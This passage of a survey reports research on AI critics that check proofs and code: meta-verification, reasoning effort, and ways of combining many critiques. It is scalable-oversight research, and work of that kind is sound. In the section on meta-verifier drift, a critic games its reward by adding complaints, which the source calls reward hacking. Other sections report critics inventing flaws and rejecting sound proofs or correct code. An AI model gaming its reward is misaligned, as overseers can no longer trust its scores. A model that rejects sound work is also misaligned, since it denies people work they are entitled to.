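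Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

These results are good evidence about the proofs, because experts graded them independently. They also show that the critic can accept a sound proof. If it wrongly rejected a proof 5% of the time, that proof would have less than a 4% chance of passing 64 independent checks. But the original score reward already penalised false alarms on sound proofs, whereas meta-verification was meant to stop the critic from inventing flaws in bad ones. A generator can reach a good final proof even if the critic invented many flaws in earlier drafts. Shao and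 colleagues report that when the system failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the genuine issues in its proof. However, they give no count, and they did not train a comparable system without meta-verification.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA later adapted the method in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They fine-tuned one model on 414,890 examples, including 52,016 for meta-verification. They trained a second model by reinforcement learning, with a reward close to DeepSeek's but without the self-critique term. Each model judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it a 1. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

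That competition also exposed a weakness in checking models with other models, which can miss the same errors. The system's own judgements implied a total of about 32 points, as did those of an independent panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, to which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot", though the error was only two points.

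### Comparing critiques with an expert's notes

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, describes a verifier trained with a different kind of meta-verification. Experts annotated about 2,000 proofs of university-level problems, noting the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and what was wrong. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120B, compares each critique with these notes, so it doesn't have to determine independently whether a complaint is true. It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

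A critique of a flawed proof earns 1 if it finds all the relevant errors without making a significant false complaint. It earns 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few unimportant false complaints, and 0.5 if it correctly rejects the proof but gives poor reasons. A wrong verdict earns 0. DeepSeek's reward is harsher, since a correct rejection based entirely on invented flaws also earns 0.

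The researchers started with the open-weight model Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested each change on 94 proofs kept out of training. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of sound proofs accepted.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward only | 67.3% | 34.5% | 66.4 |
| Meta-verification reward instead | 72.1% | 33.9% | 69.0 |
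| + more expert annotations | 79.8% | 43.2% | 66.4 |
| + repaired proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 79.1 |
| + eight passes, all of which must accept | 85.0% | 20.6% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting | 80.0% | 36.8% | 70.6 |

Replacing the verdict reward with the meta-verification reward raised the catch rate by 4.8 points and left the false-alarm rate almost unchanged. The new reward favours accepting a proof unless the critic is two-thirds sure that it is flawed, because a rejection for poor reasons earns only half the reward. The catch rate rose anyway, which suggests that the critic became better at finding real errors. However, the test set had only 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs.

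Models that compare two answers provide similar evidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones, and the average accuracy of a 7B model's choices on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its benchmark scores.) So rewarding good reasons seems to improve verdicts a little as well.

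The largest gain in the *AdvancedMathBench* study came from adding repaired proofs to the training data. The researchers had chosen difficult proofs for experts to annotate, and most were flawed, so training on more of them pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything. To balance the data, the researchers had models fix flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, checked the repairs with stronger models, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of sound ones. This cut the false-alarm rate from 43.2% to 18.6%. The extra examples may also have taught the verifier how much detail experts expect, which GPT-5.5 often misjudges. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or choice of notation.

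The final lead of 11.5 points over GPT-5.5 is large, but the comparison favours the trained verifier. Its pipeline uses eight passes, although it still leads by 8.5 points with one. The pipeline also includes a reference solution, which the benchmark doesn't give to the models it tests. The 94 proofs were new to the verifier, but it had trained on many other proofs from the same benchmark, so its training data may have included some of the same problems.

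The F1 of 82.1 also measures only verdicts, not the reasons that meta-verification was meant to improve. Grading the reasons can greatly affect how critics compare. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when the meta-verifier also graded its reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9%, but its reasons were usually good, so its score fell only to 35.0%. The study gives no such score for the trained verifier.

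### Who checks the meta-verifier?

If a critic needs checking because it makes things up, its meta-verifier might need checking too. Shao and colleagues respond that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, the same assumption that motivates critics, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. The meta-verifier's task is also easier because it never has to look for missed errors.

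Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of this idea with 32 graduates. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from school exams, people who worked alone were right 66.3% of the time. People who critiqued two earlier answers were right 82.5% of the time, and people who also reviewed two such critiques were right 90.6% of the time. Each stage took about 15 minutes. Later participants benefited from the earlier ones' work, though. A majority vote among five people working alone, which takes about as much total effort, was right 81.8% of the time. Reviewing critiques was still more accurate than the vote, by about 9 percentage points in mathematics and 2 to 5 points on four other tests.

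The AI models of the time gained much less. On MATH questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with critiques and to 35.2% with critiques of critiques. When both original answers were wrong, its critiques almost never arrived at the right one. Those models are now old, and the task was to answer a question rather than confirm a specific flaw.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this more directly by having models judge whether critiques of pairs of answers were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time unaided and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with those in a human critique. With the same help, GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The test used only 49 critiques, but the wide gap suggests that models still struggle to confirm a complaint without an expert's notes. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was trained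 for the task and may do better, but Shao and colleagues do not report how often it agrees with experts. The *AdvancedMathBench* approach is easier to trust, but it needs an expert to annotate every training proof, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier can grade critiques of any new proof.

A meta-verifier can also become less accurate as the critic changes. The same study trained a model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, so that it could reward critiques where no human one existed. When the researchers left this model fixed, its accuracy gradually fell as the critic learned to write different critiques. Updating it alongside the critic kept its accuracy high, but required a continuing supply of human critiques. When the researchers rewarded the critic for the share of human complaints it repeated, it raised its score without getting better (reward hacking), probably because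 adding complaints can never lower that share. They used F1 instead, which also penalises complaints that the human didn't make.

For images, a program can sometimes replace the meta-verifier. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge whether a picture matches its description and to draw a box around anything wrong. The reward for the box is its overlap with the correct one, so there is no grading model to fool. Rewarding boxes this way worked as well as having a model grade written explanations. For a critic based on Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on a visual-checking benchmark rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with boxes and to 67.0% with explanations.

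Zhang and colleagues also question whether developers should multiply the two rewards, as DeepSeek did. If the verdict is wrong, the product is zero however good the explanation is, so a weak critic learns little about explaining errors. Training verdicts and boxes as separate tasks raised accuracy by less than one point, to 68.0%. A proof has nothing like a box that would capture the whole complaint. A program can compare the step a critic marks as wrong with a known label, as in the Lean-based training described earlier, but it can't check whether the critic has explained the error correctly.

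## Longer deliberation by a single critic

Developers can also strengthen a critic after training by letting it reason longer before it writes a critique. Many reasoning models now have an effort setting that controls this. In most recent experiments, critics caught more flawed answers at higher effort. It is less clear whether they also flag more sound answers as flawed, partly because researchers can't always tell which answers are sound.

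### Three Claude models at three effort levels

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed every patch once at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in total. The critic saw the issue and the patched code in a container without internet access, where it could run commands and write its own tests. It was told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

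All 90 patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. A patch counted as wrong if it failed SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests based on the official fixes. This gave 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones. After collecting the reviews, the researchers rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11, leaving 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
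|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents |
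| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

From low to high effort, the catch rate rose from 33% to 55% for Opus, from 35% to 51% for Sonnet and from 22% to 49% for Haiku. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted only 1 that it had caught at low effort. Only the Opus study was preregistered, with its hypotheses and analysis plan publicly filed before the main run. The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because the researchers settled on those hypotheses after the data were collected. Haiku's improvement was as clear as Opus's, but Sonnet's narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

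Opus made nearly all of its gain between low and medium effort, at a cost of 41 cents for each extra wrong patch caught. Going from medium to high caught only one more and cost $2.30. Sonnet caught 3 more wrong patches at medium than at low, and 6 more at high than at medium. For Haiku, those gains were 8 and 7. The amount of thinking at a given setting differs between models. At high effort, Haiku's median review used about 4,100 thinking tokens, nearly four times as many as Opus's. The setting also affects how often a model uses tools, so the study can't isolate the effect of thinking.

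Opus skipped thinking in 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews and accepted the patch every time. Twelve of those patches were correct and six were wrong. Its low false-alarm rate at low effort is therefore partly due to accepting patches by default.

Shen and colleagues also used Claude models to classify the reasons for the verdicts, without human checks. In 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the critic named the defect that the stronger tests check, and in another 23 it named part of the defect. The share of wrong patches that Opus rejected while fully naming the defect rose from 22% at low effort to 40% at high effort. The other two models showed similar increases, so the extra catches were not just luck.

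In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the critic described the defect in its feedback but passed the patch anyway. Extra effort may therefore change the critic's judgement about whether a defect matters, as well as help it find more defects.

The critic rarely hallucinated flaws. Of its 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 were based on a real defect that the official fix also has, 5 on a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and only one on a defect that didn't exist. Being able to run code probably helped, since 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included either a concrete input with its output or a command the critic had run and its result.

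### Which patches were really wrong

The labels are the weakest part of the study. Claude Opus 5.5 read the issues and judged that 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong had failed a test of something the issue may not require. It judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6. A critic is arguably right to accept a patch that does everything the issue requires, even if it fails such a test.

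Without those 32 patches, high effort still beat low effort in all three models. Opus, for example, accepted 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches at high effort and 13 at low effort. But with so few patches, none of these differences met the study's significance threshold.

Counting the 32 patches as sound, which Shen and colleagues did not do, is a harsher test. Opus's catch rate would then rise from 43% at low effort to 65% at high, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 15% to 25%. The ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate, which determines precision for a given pool of patches, would fall slightly from 2.9 to 2.6, whereas it rises from 5.7 to 9.5 with the study's own labels. Depending on how these patches are labeled, more effort either made Opus considerably better at telling good patches from bad ones or mostly made it stricter. The true effect probably lies between the two, since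 a patch can contain a real bug not described in the issue.

The flat false-alarm rates also depend on the relabelling. Under the original labels, Opus rejected 3 of 30 correct patches at low effort and 5 at high effort, Sonnet rejected 2 and 6, and Haiku rejected 2 and 5. The corrections may well be right, but the researchers made them after the critics had given their verdicts, which can bias labels towards the critic. Catch rates are higher at high effort under both sets of labels.

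To measure how much verdicts vary between runs, the researchers had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort. No verdict changed, although a sample this small can't rule out a rate of change as high as 16%. They did not repeat any reviews at lower effort or with the smaller models.

Results on private code might also differ, because Opus often knew Django's official fixes from training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix from the issue alone, and 31% when it could recall only part. Harder issues could explain this gap, but Opus was not a reliable critic even when it remembered the fix.

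The first two authors also have a commercial or professional interest in the subject. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool in which an AI critic reviews every code push, and Hanling Zhang is a member of the project. They published the data and analysis code but kept the full transcripts private.

### How many rejections would be mistaken

Shen and colleagues don't report the critics' precision, but the following calculation estimates it from their totals. Across all nine settings, 205 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches ended in rejection, a catch rate of 41.4%. So did 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches, a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. In the released SWE-ABS results, 16.7% of the Django patches that passed the original tests were wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, the critics would reject:

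- 167 × 0.414 ≈ 69 wrong patches
- 833 × 0.086 ≈ 71 correct patches

precision = 69 / (69 + 71) ≈ 49%

On average, about half of all rejections would therefore be mistaken, even though the critics rejected fewer than 1 in 10 correct patches. The share varies widely between settings. It would be 53% for Opus at low effort and 66% at high effort, but only 27% for Haiku at medium effort.

These figures are rough because the study had few correct patches. Two false alarms among 35 patches are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 19%, which would put Opus's precision at high effort between 37% and 87%. A rejection also counts as "mistaken" simply because it disagrees with the label. Most of the false alarms described real defects that the official fix shares, so a developer might want to know about some of them.

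### Why known issues can't credit new finds

In their work on OpenAI's deployed code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues report instead that additional compute mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. They collected comments that an earlier reviewing model had made and people had verified, then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with varying amounts of compute. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that had gone into writing the code, it caught a large share of the serious known issues. Their graphs of this experiment show only the share of issues caught, so it isn't clear how far false alarms fell.

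The choice of test cases may explain much of the difference from the Claude study. A model had already found OpenAI's known issues, so a newer model could be expected to find many of them quickly. The wrong Django patches, by contrast, had passed a benchmark's tests. On small budgets, OpenAI's critic also lost more of its catch rate on model-written code than on human-written code, so low-budget reviews may be less worthwhile for AI-written code.

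A set of known issues also can't give a critic credit for finding anything new. Suppose a code change contains five bugs, and the earlier model found two of them. A critic with a small budget reports those two, while the same critic with a large budget reports four:

| Budget | Bugs reported | Catch rate on known bugs | True catch rate | Precision if unlisted complaints count as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
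| Small | 2 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Large | 4 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The larger budget doubled the number of real bugs found, but the measured catch rate did not change. If the researchers treated every unlisted complaint as false, the better critic would look worse. The only remedy is to check the new complaints by hand, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not include this step.

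Longer deliberation can still produce large gains on a test set of known bugs if the bugs are hard enough. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built such a set from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found only later. Raising the effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, from its lowest to its highest setting increased its catch rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.

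The benchmark doesn't count comments that don't match a known bug, so it can't measure false alarms. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to be more comprehensive, it made 9.3 comments per change on the pre-merge set, up from 5.8. But the share of known bugs caught by its top ten comments rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%. The additional comments could describe previously unknown bugs, nitpicks or hallucinated flaws.

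Yang and colleagues also found a reason thinking longer might help. Their critics opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most failures therefore came from misunderstanding code the critic had already looked at. In one case, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

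### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that asking a critic to explain its verdict, which people sometimes do to make it more careful, can greatly increase false alarms. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether each program met its requirement. The models could not run the programs. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

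The effect was largest for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, its false-alarm rate was 26.2% with the simplest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain its verdict, and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. With the longest prompt, it caught 4 more buggy programs than with the simplest one but rejected 77 more correct ones.

The effect was smaller or different in other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate on the same tasks rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for only an explanation reduced its false alarms on all three benchmarks, but asking for a fix as well increased them.

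This result doesn't show that thinking longer makes critics worse, because the longest prompt told the model to answer yes or no before giving its explanation and fix. Language models write their output in order, so an explanation that follows a verdict can't have informed it. Only the prompt changed before the verdict, and asking what is wrong and how to fix it may suggest that something is wrong. Jin and Chen therefore measured the effect of demanding faults, while the Claude study measured the effect of more work before the verdict.

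The complaints also differed from those in the Claude study. In 48% of the false rejections with an explanation, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary that the program handled correctly, and in 12% it misread the task. Most of these false alarms were therefore hallucinated flaws, and complaints about style or speed were comparatively rare.

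Running the proposed fix exposed many false alarms. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the critic's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and some extra ones written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, they changed the verdict to accept. Averaged over the five models, this cut the false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models accepted slightly more of the buggy programs. The filter relies on the benchmark's tests, and a developer who had such good tests would have less need for a critic. On a benchmark with weaker tests, more bugs got through.

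### When more thinking helps a judge

Other studies have varied the reasoning of models that give only a verdict, a score or a preference. The gains can be large for small models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking improved accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead improved accuracy by only 4.5 points and used 4.5 times as much compute as thinking did.

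More thinking can also make existing instructions more useful. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model on judging AI-written clinical notes, a task in which models tend to overlook omissions. With the same prompt, the judge scored 0.546 on 151 pairs of notes with no reasoning and 0.669 with high reasoning effort. The researchers had selected the prompt by testing candidates on a model with reasoning turned off, so they may have discarded instructions that would have worked well with more thinking.

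Stronger models often have less to gain from additional reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the room for improvement shrinks as models grow, because large judges are already fairly accurate without reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports a similar plateau for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded 200 olympiad proofs using a reference solution. It agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 84% of the time at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. More reasoning did substantially improve GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper model, on the same task.

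Longer reasoning sometimes makes a critic less accurate. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small models both with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. On mathematics, the quick verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 models, typically by 2 to 7 points on the benchmarks where it helped. But reasoning was more accurate for 8 of the 13 on general questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

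The mathematics result is less surprising given that the judge already had the correct answer and often needed only to compare two numbers. The quick prompt also told the judge to look only at the final answer, so the length of the reasoning was not the only thing that changed. A solution counted as correct whenever its final answer matched, so a judge could lose marks for noticing a real error in the working. The experiment shows that long reasoning can be wasteful when checking a known answer, but it provides little evidence about finding flaws in a proof or a program.

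In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a Qwen3-32B verifier got worse at telling good items from bad ones as the items got longer. In one of two domains, this decline was steeper with thinking switched on.

The case for longer deliberation is strongest for checking long mathematical arguments. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in model-written solutions to recent competition problems. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised balanced F1, calculated here over steps instead of whole proofs, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 also improved, by 12.3% in relative terms. Weak critics on this benchmark usually failed by accepting almost every step, so much of the improvement probably came from catching more errors.

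Pandit and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement from many quick judgements. They sampled up to 16 low-effort outputs from gpt-oss-20B and took a majority vote on each step, but this did little better than a single low-effort output. They argue that this is because each step of a proof depends on the ones before it, so a critic needs time to work through them in order. But a majority vote is only one way to combine critiques, and it can't catch an error that most of the quick judgements miss.

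## Combining many critiques of the same answer

Developers can sample many critiques of an answer and combine their verdicts instead of having one critic think for longer. The outcome depends heavily on the rule for combining the verdicts.

Suppose a critic has catch rate C and false-alarm rate F, and each of its k critiques is independent of the others. A flawed answer then escapes only if every critique misses the flaw, which has probability (1 − C)^k. Under pessimistic aggregation, where one complaint is enough to reject,

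catch rate = 1 − (1 − C)^k

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F)^k

If a critic has a catch rate C of 40% and a false-alarm rate F of 5%, eight critiques raise C to 1 − 0.6^8 ≈ 98% and F to 1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%. The ratio C/F falls from 8 to about 2.9, so if 10% of answers are flawed, precision falls from 47% to 25%.

A majority vote has the opposite problem and misses most flawed answers. It needs five of the eight critiques to report a problem, but on average only 3.2 do so when the answer is flawed. The catch rate drops to 17%, compared with 40% for a single critique. Adding more critiques lowers it further, because the share that report a problem settles near 40% and almost never reaches a majority. Voting raises the catch rate only when C is above one half.

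A developer can also require some other number of complaints, m. The chance that a flawed answer gets at least m complaints is

Σ (k choose j) × C^j × (1 − C)^(k − j), summed from j = m to k

and the same formula with F gives the false-alarm rate. For eight critiques:

| Complaints needed to reject | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pessimistic) | 98% | 34% | 25% |
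| 2 | 89% | 6% | 63% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.6% | 93% |
| 5 (majority) | 17% | 0.002% | 99.9% |

Requiring two or three complaints improves real critics much less than this calculation predicts, because their critiques are not independent. If they were, the requirement would turn a mediocre critic into an excellent one.

### Shared blind spots and repeated false complaints

C is an average over many answers, and some flaws are much easier to see than others. In the extreme case, a critic always catches the same 40% of flawed answers and never the rest, so eight critiques still catch 40%. Any variation between answers makes the combined catch rate lower than the formula predicts. Likewise, if a critic misreads the same 5% of sound answers every time, its false-alarm rate stays at 5% however many critiques it writes. Repeated false complaints therefore do less damage than expected under pessimistic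 aggregation, but a rule that requires agreement doesn't filter them out.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both effects. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All the functions had passed a set of visible tests, but 110 failed a hidden set and 150 passed it. The critic also reviewed programs from SciCode, a collection of scientific programming problems. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-critique rate.

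| Programs | Rate | One critique | Eight critiques, if independent | Eight critiques, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Catch rate | 10.7% | 60% | 30.0% |
| Scientific | Catch rate | 61.7% | over 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Scientific | False-alarm rate | 19.8% | 83% | 36.0% |

On the general programs, the eight critiques together had a false-alarm rate of 16.0%. The gains in catch rate were shrinking, but the eighth critique still added about 1.9 percentage points.

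Some of the missed bugs may have been impossible to find. Critiques from three model families included no serious complaint about 57 of the 110 failing functions. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these 57 cases, the written task did not determine the result that the hidden tests expected. Sampling more critiques would not reliably reveal such unstated requirements.

Sampling also can't help if the critiques hardly vary. Dong ran one Claude critic at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Its verdict changed between readings for only 3 of the 110 failing functions.

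False complaints are often just as persistent. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication of Jin and Chen's study of review prompts, sampled a second verdict in each of 167 cases where a critic had rejected a correct program. The critic rejected the program again in 139 of them (83%).

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, with n judges and an average correlation r, is

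n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r, or about 4.8, so any number of judges with this correlation would provide less information than five independent ones.

Models also tend to find the same bugs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Other models found one of these bugs 87% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine runs, but 5% of the time when Luna had missed it in all nine.

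Mixing models raised the catch rate in Dong's experiment, but it also led to more rejections of passing functions. Twenty critiques from three model families caught 48.2% of the failing functions and rejected 36.0% of the passing ones. The ratio of these rates, C/F, was 1.3, compared with 1.9 for eight critiques from GPT-5.6 Terra alone.

### Pessimistic verification

Pessimistic aggregation suits mathematical proofs better than these results suggest, because critics of proofs more often miss errors than invent them. DeepSeekMath-V2's requirement that a proof pass 64 checks is an example. Huang and colleagues studied the rule in its own right and tested three ways of producing the critiques:

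- **Simple:** the critic checks the whole proof n times.
- **Vertical:** a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines. The critic sees the whole proof each time but looks for errors in only one chunk.
- **Progressive:** the critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. After n rounds this takes at most 2^n − 1 checks. A proof drops out after the first round that finds an error, so obvious errors cost little.

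The progressive version worked best overall. On 300 graded olympiad proofs, three rounds raised GPT-5 mini's catch rate from about 68% to 84%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. The paper does not report the baseline catch rate, but it can be calculated from the paper's other scores. A majority vote over repeated checks of the whole proof gave almost no improvement.

The next table compares costs. The token counts give input tokens less weight because they are cheaper.

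| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | One check | 78 | 3,000 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-5 mini | Simple, 12 checks | 87 | 35,700 | 7.1 cents |
| GPT-5 mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 85 | 7,100 | 1.4 cents |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52 | 3,100 | 0.1 cents |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 checks | 77 | 40,700 | 1.8 cents |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 79 | 11,700 | 0.5 cents |

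Progressive checking achieved similar scores with a fifth to a third of the compute. Part of the saving comes from stopping early on flawed proofs, so it would be smaller if most proofs were sound.

Balanced F1 also overstates how well the method would work when flaws are rare. If only 10% of proofs were flawed, GPT-5 mini's precision would fall from about 49% with one check to 40% with progressive checking. Both figures are probably too low, because in the manual recheck described earlier, 10 of GPT-5 mini's 20 "false" alarms pointed to a critical error and only 4 were nonsense.

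These critics also guided revisions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs using 12 simple checks, and 22 when it used progressive checks. Progressive checks also used a quarter fewer tokens than the simple checks. However, four of the five points separating the two kinds of checks came from one problem, and the comparison covers a single set of proofs for each method.

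### Requiring critiques to agree

The number of complaints needed to reject an answer can be adjusted. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this number on Chinese grammar correction. Its critic reads a sentence and an attempted correction, then writes a critique, and a second model revises the attempt. When there are several critiques, the second model makes a separate revision for each, and a program keeps only the character-level edits that enough of the revisions share.

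With six critiques, requiring more of them to support an edit generally raised precision (the share of edits that were right) and lowered the catch rate (the share of needed edits that the system made). Requiring support from about half of the critiques gave the best balance on a score that favours precision. The researchers then varied the number of critiques and always required a strict majority.

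| Critiques | Agreement needed | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 55.2% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 54.8% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 52.7% | 40.8% |

The catch rate goes up and down as critiques are added because a larger share of them must agree when their number is even. Five critiques improved precision by 6 points without lowering the catch rate, and a sixth didn't help further. Most of the benefit came from having a critique at all, since the model's precision was only 22.7% and its catch rate 11.5% without one.

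A majority rule works here even though the catch rate is below one half, partly because the votes are on a specific edit. Two critiques that object to different things count as agreeing if a program compares only their verdicts, but not if it compares the edits they lead to. Comparing edits therefore filters out false complaints that vary from one critique to the next, but not those the critic makes repeatedly.

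Bug reports show the same trade-off. On average, only 57% of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run appeared in another run, compared with 63% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. When Paina and colleagues kept every finding from five Muse Spark runs, the share of known bugs found rose from 15.9% to 26.7%. When they kept only the findings that all ten Luna runs reported, the share of findings that matched a known bug rose from 7.0% to 10.5%. Most of the unmatched findings were also real bugs, so this second share understates precision, but its rise shows that the findings a model repeats are more likely to be ones that maintainers care about.

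Voting on verdicts can work if a single verdict is usually right. In *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, chose the better of two answers 74.0% of the time with a single verdict and 77.7% of the time with a majority vote of ten. When the model instead read all ten verdicts and wrote a final judgement, it was right 78.6% of the time, a gain over voting of only 3 of 350 questions.

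When a model applies the wrong test consistently, voting entrenches the mistake. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) gives this as the reason GPT-OSS 20B's score on one set of altered mathematics problems fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with majority voting. Voting alone probably can't explain the whole drop. A model that is right 76% of the time must be right more than half the time on at least 53% of the questions, and a vote over many samples should get those right. Some other setting, such as how the model sampled its answers, may also have changed.

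Developers can also merge critiques instead of counting them. *SWR-Bench* (2025) used one more model call to combine several reviews of a code change into a single report. The combined report had a higher F1 score, mainly because it caught more defects. CriticGPT's search also generated many critiques, but used a reward model to choose one.

### OSVERIFY: finding errors and checking each one

Pessimistic aggregation and majority voting both count how many critiques reject an answer, and differ only in the threshold for rejecting it. Sampling more critiques gives a better estimate of how often the critic would reject an answer, but doesn't change that rate. If the critic rejects some sound proofs more often than some flawed ones, no threshold can accept all the sound proofs and reject all the flawed ones.

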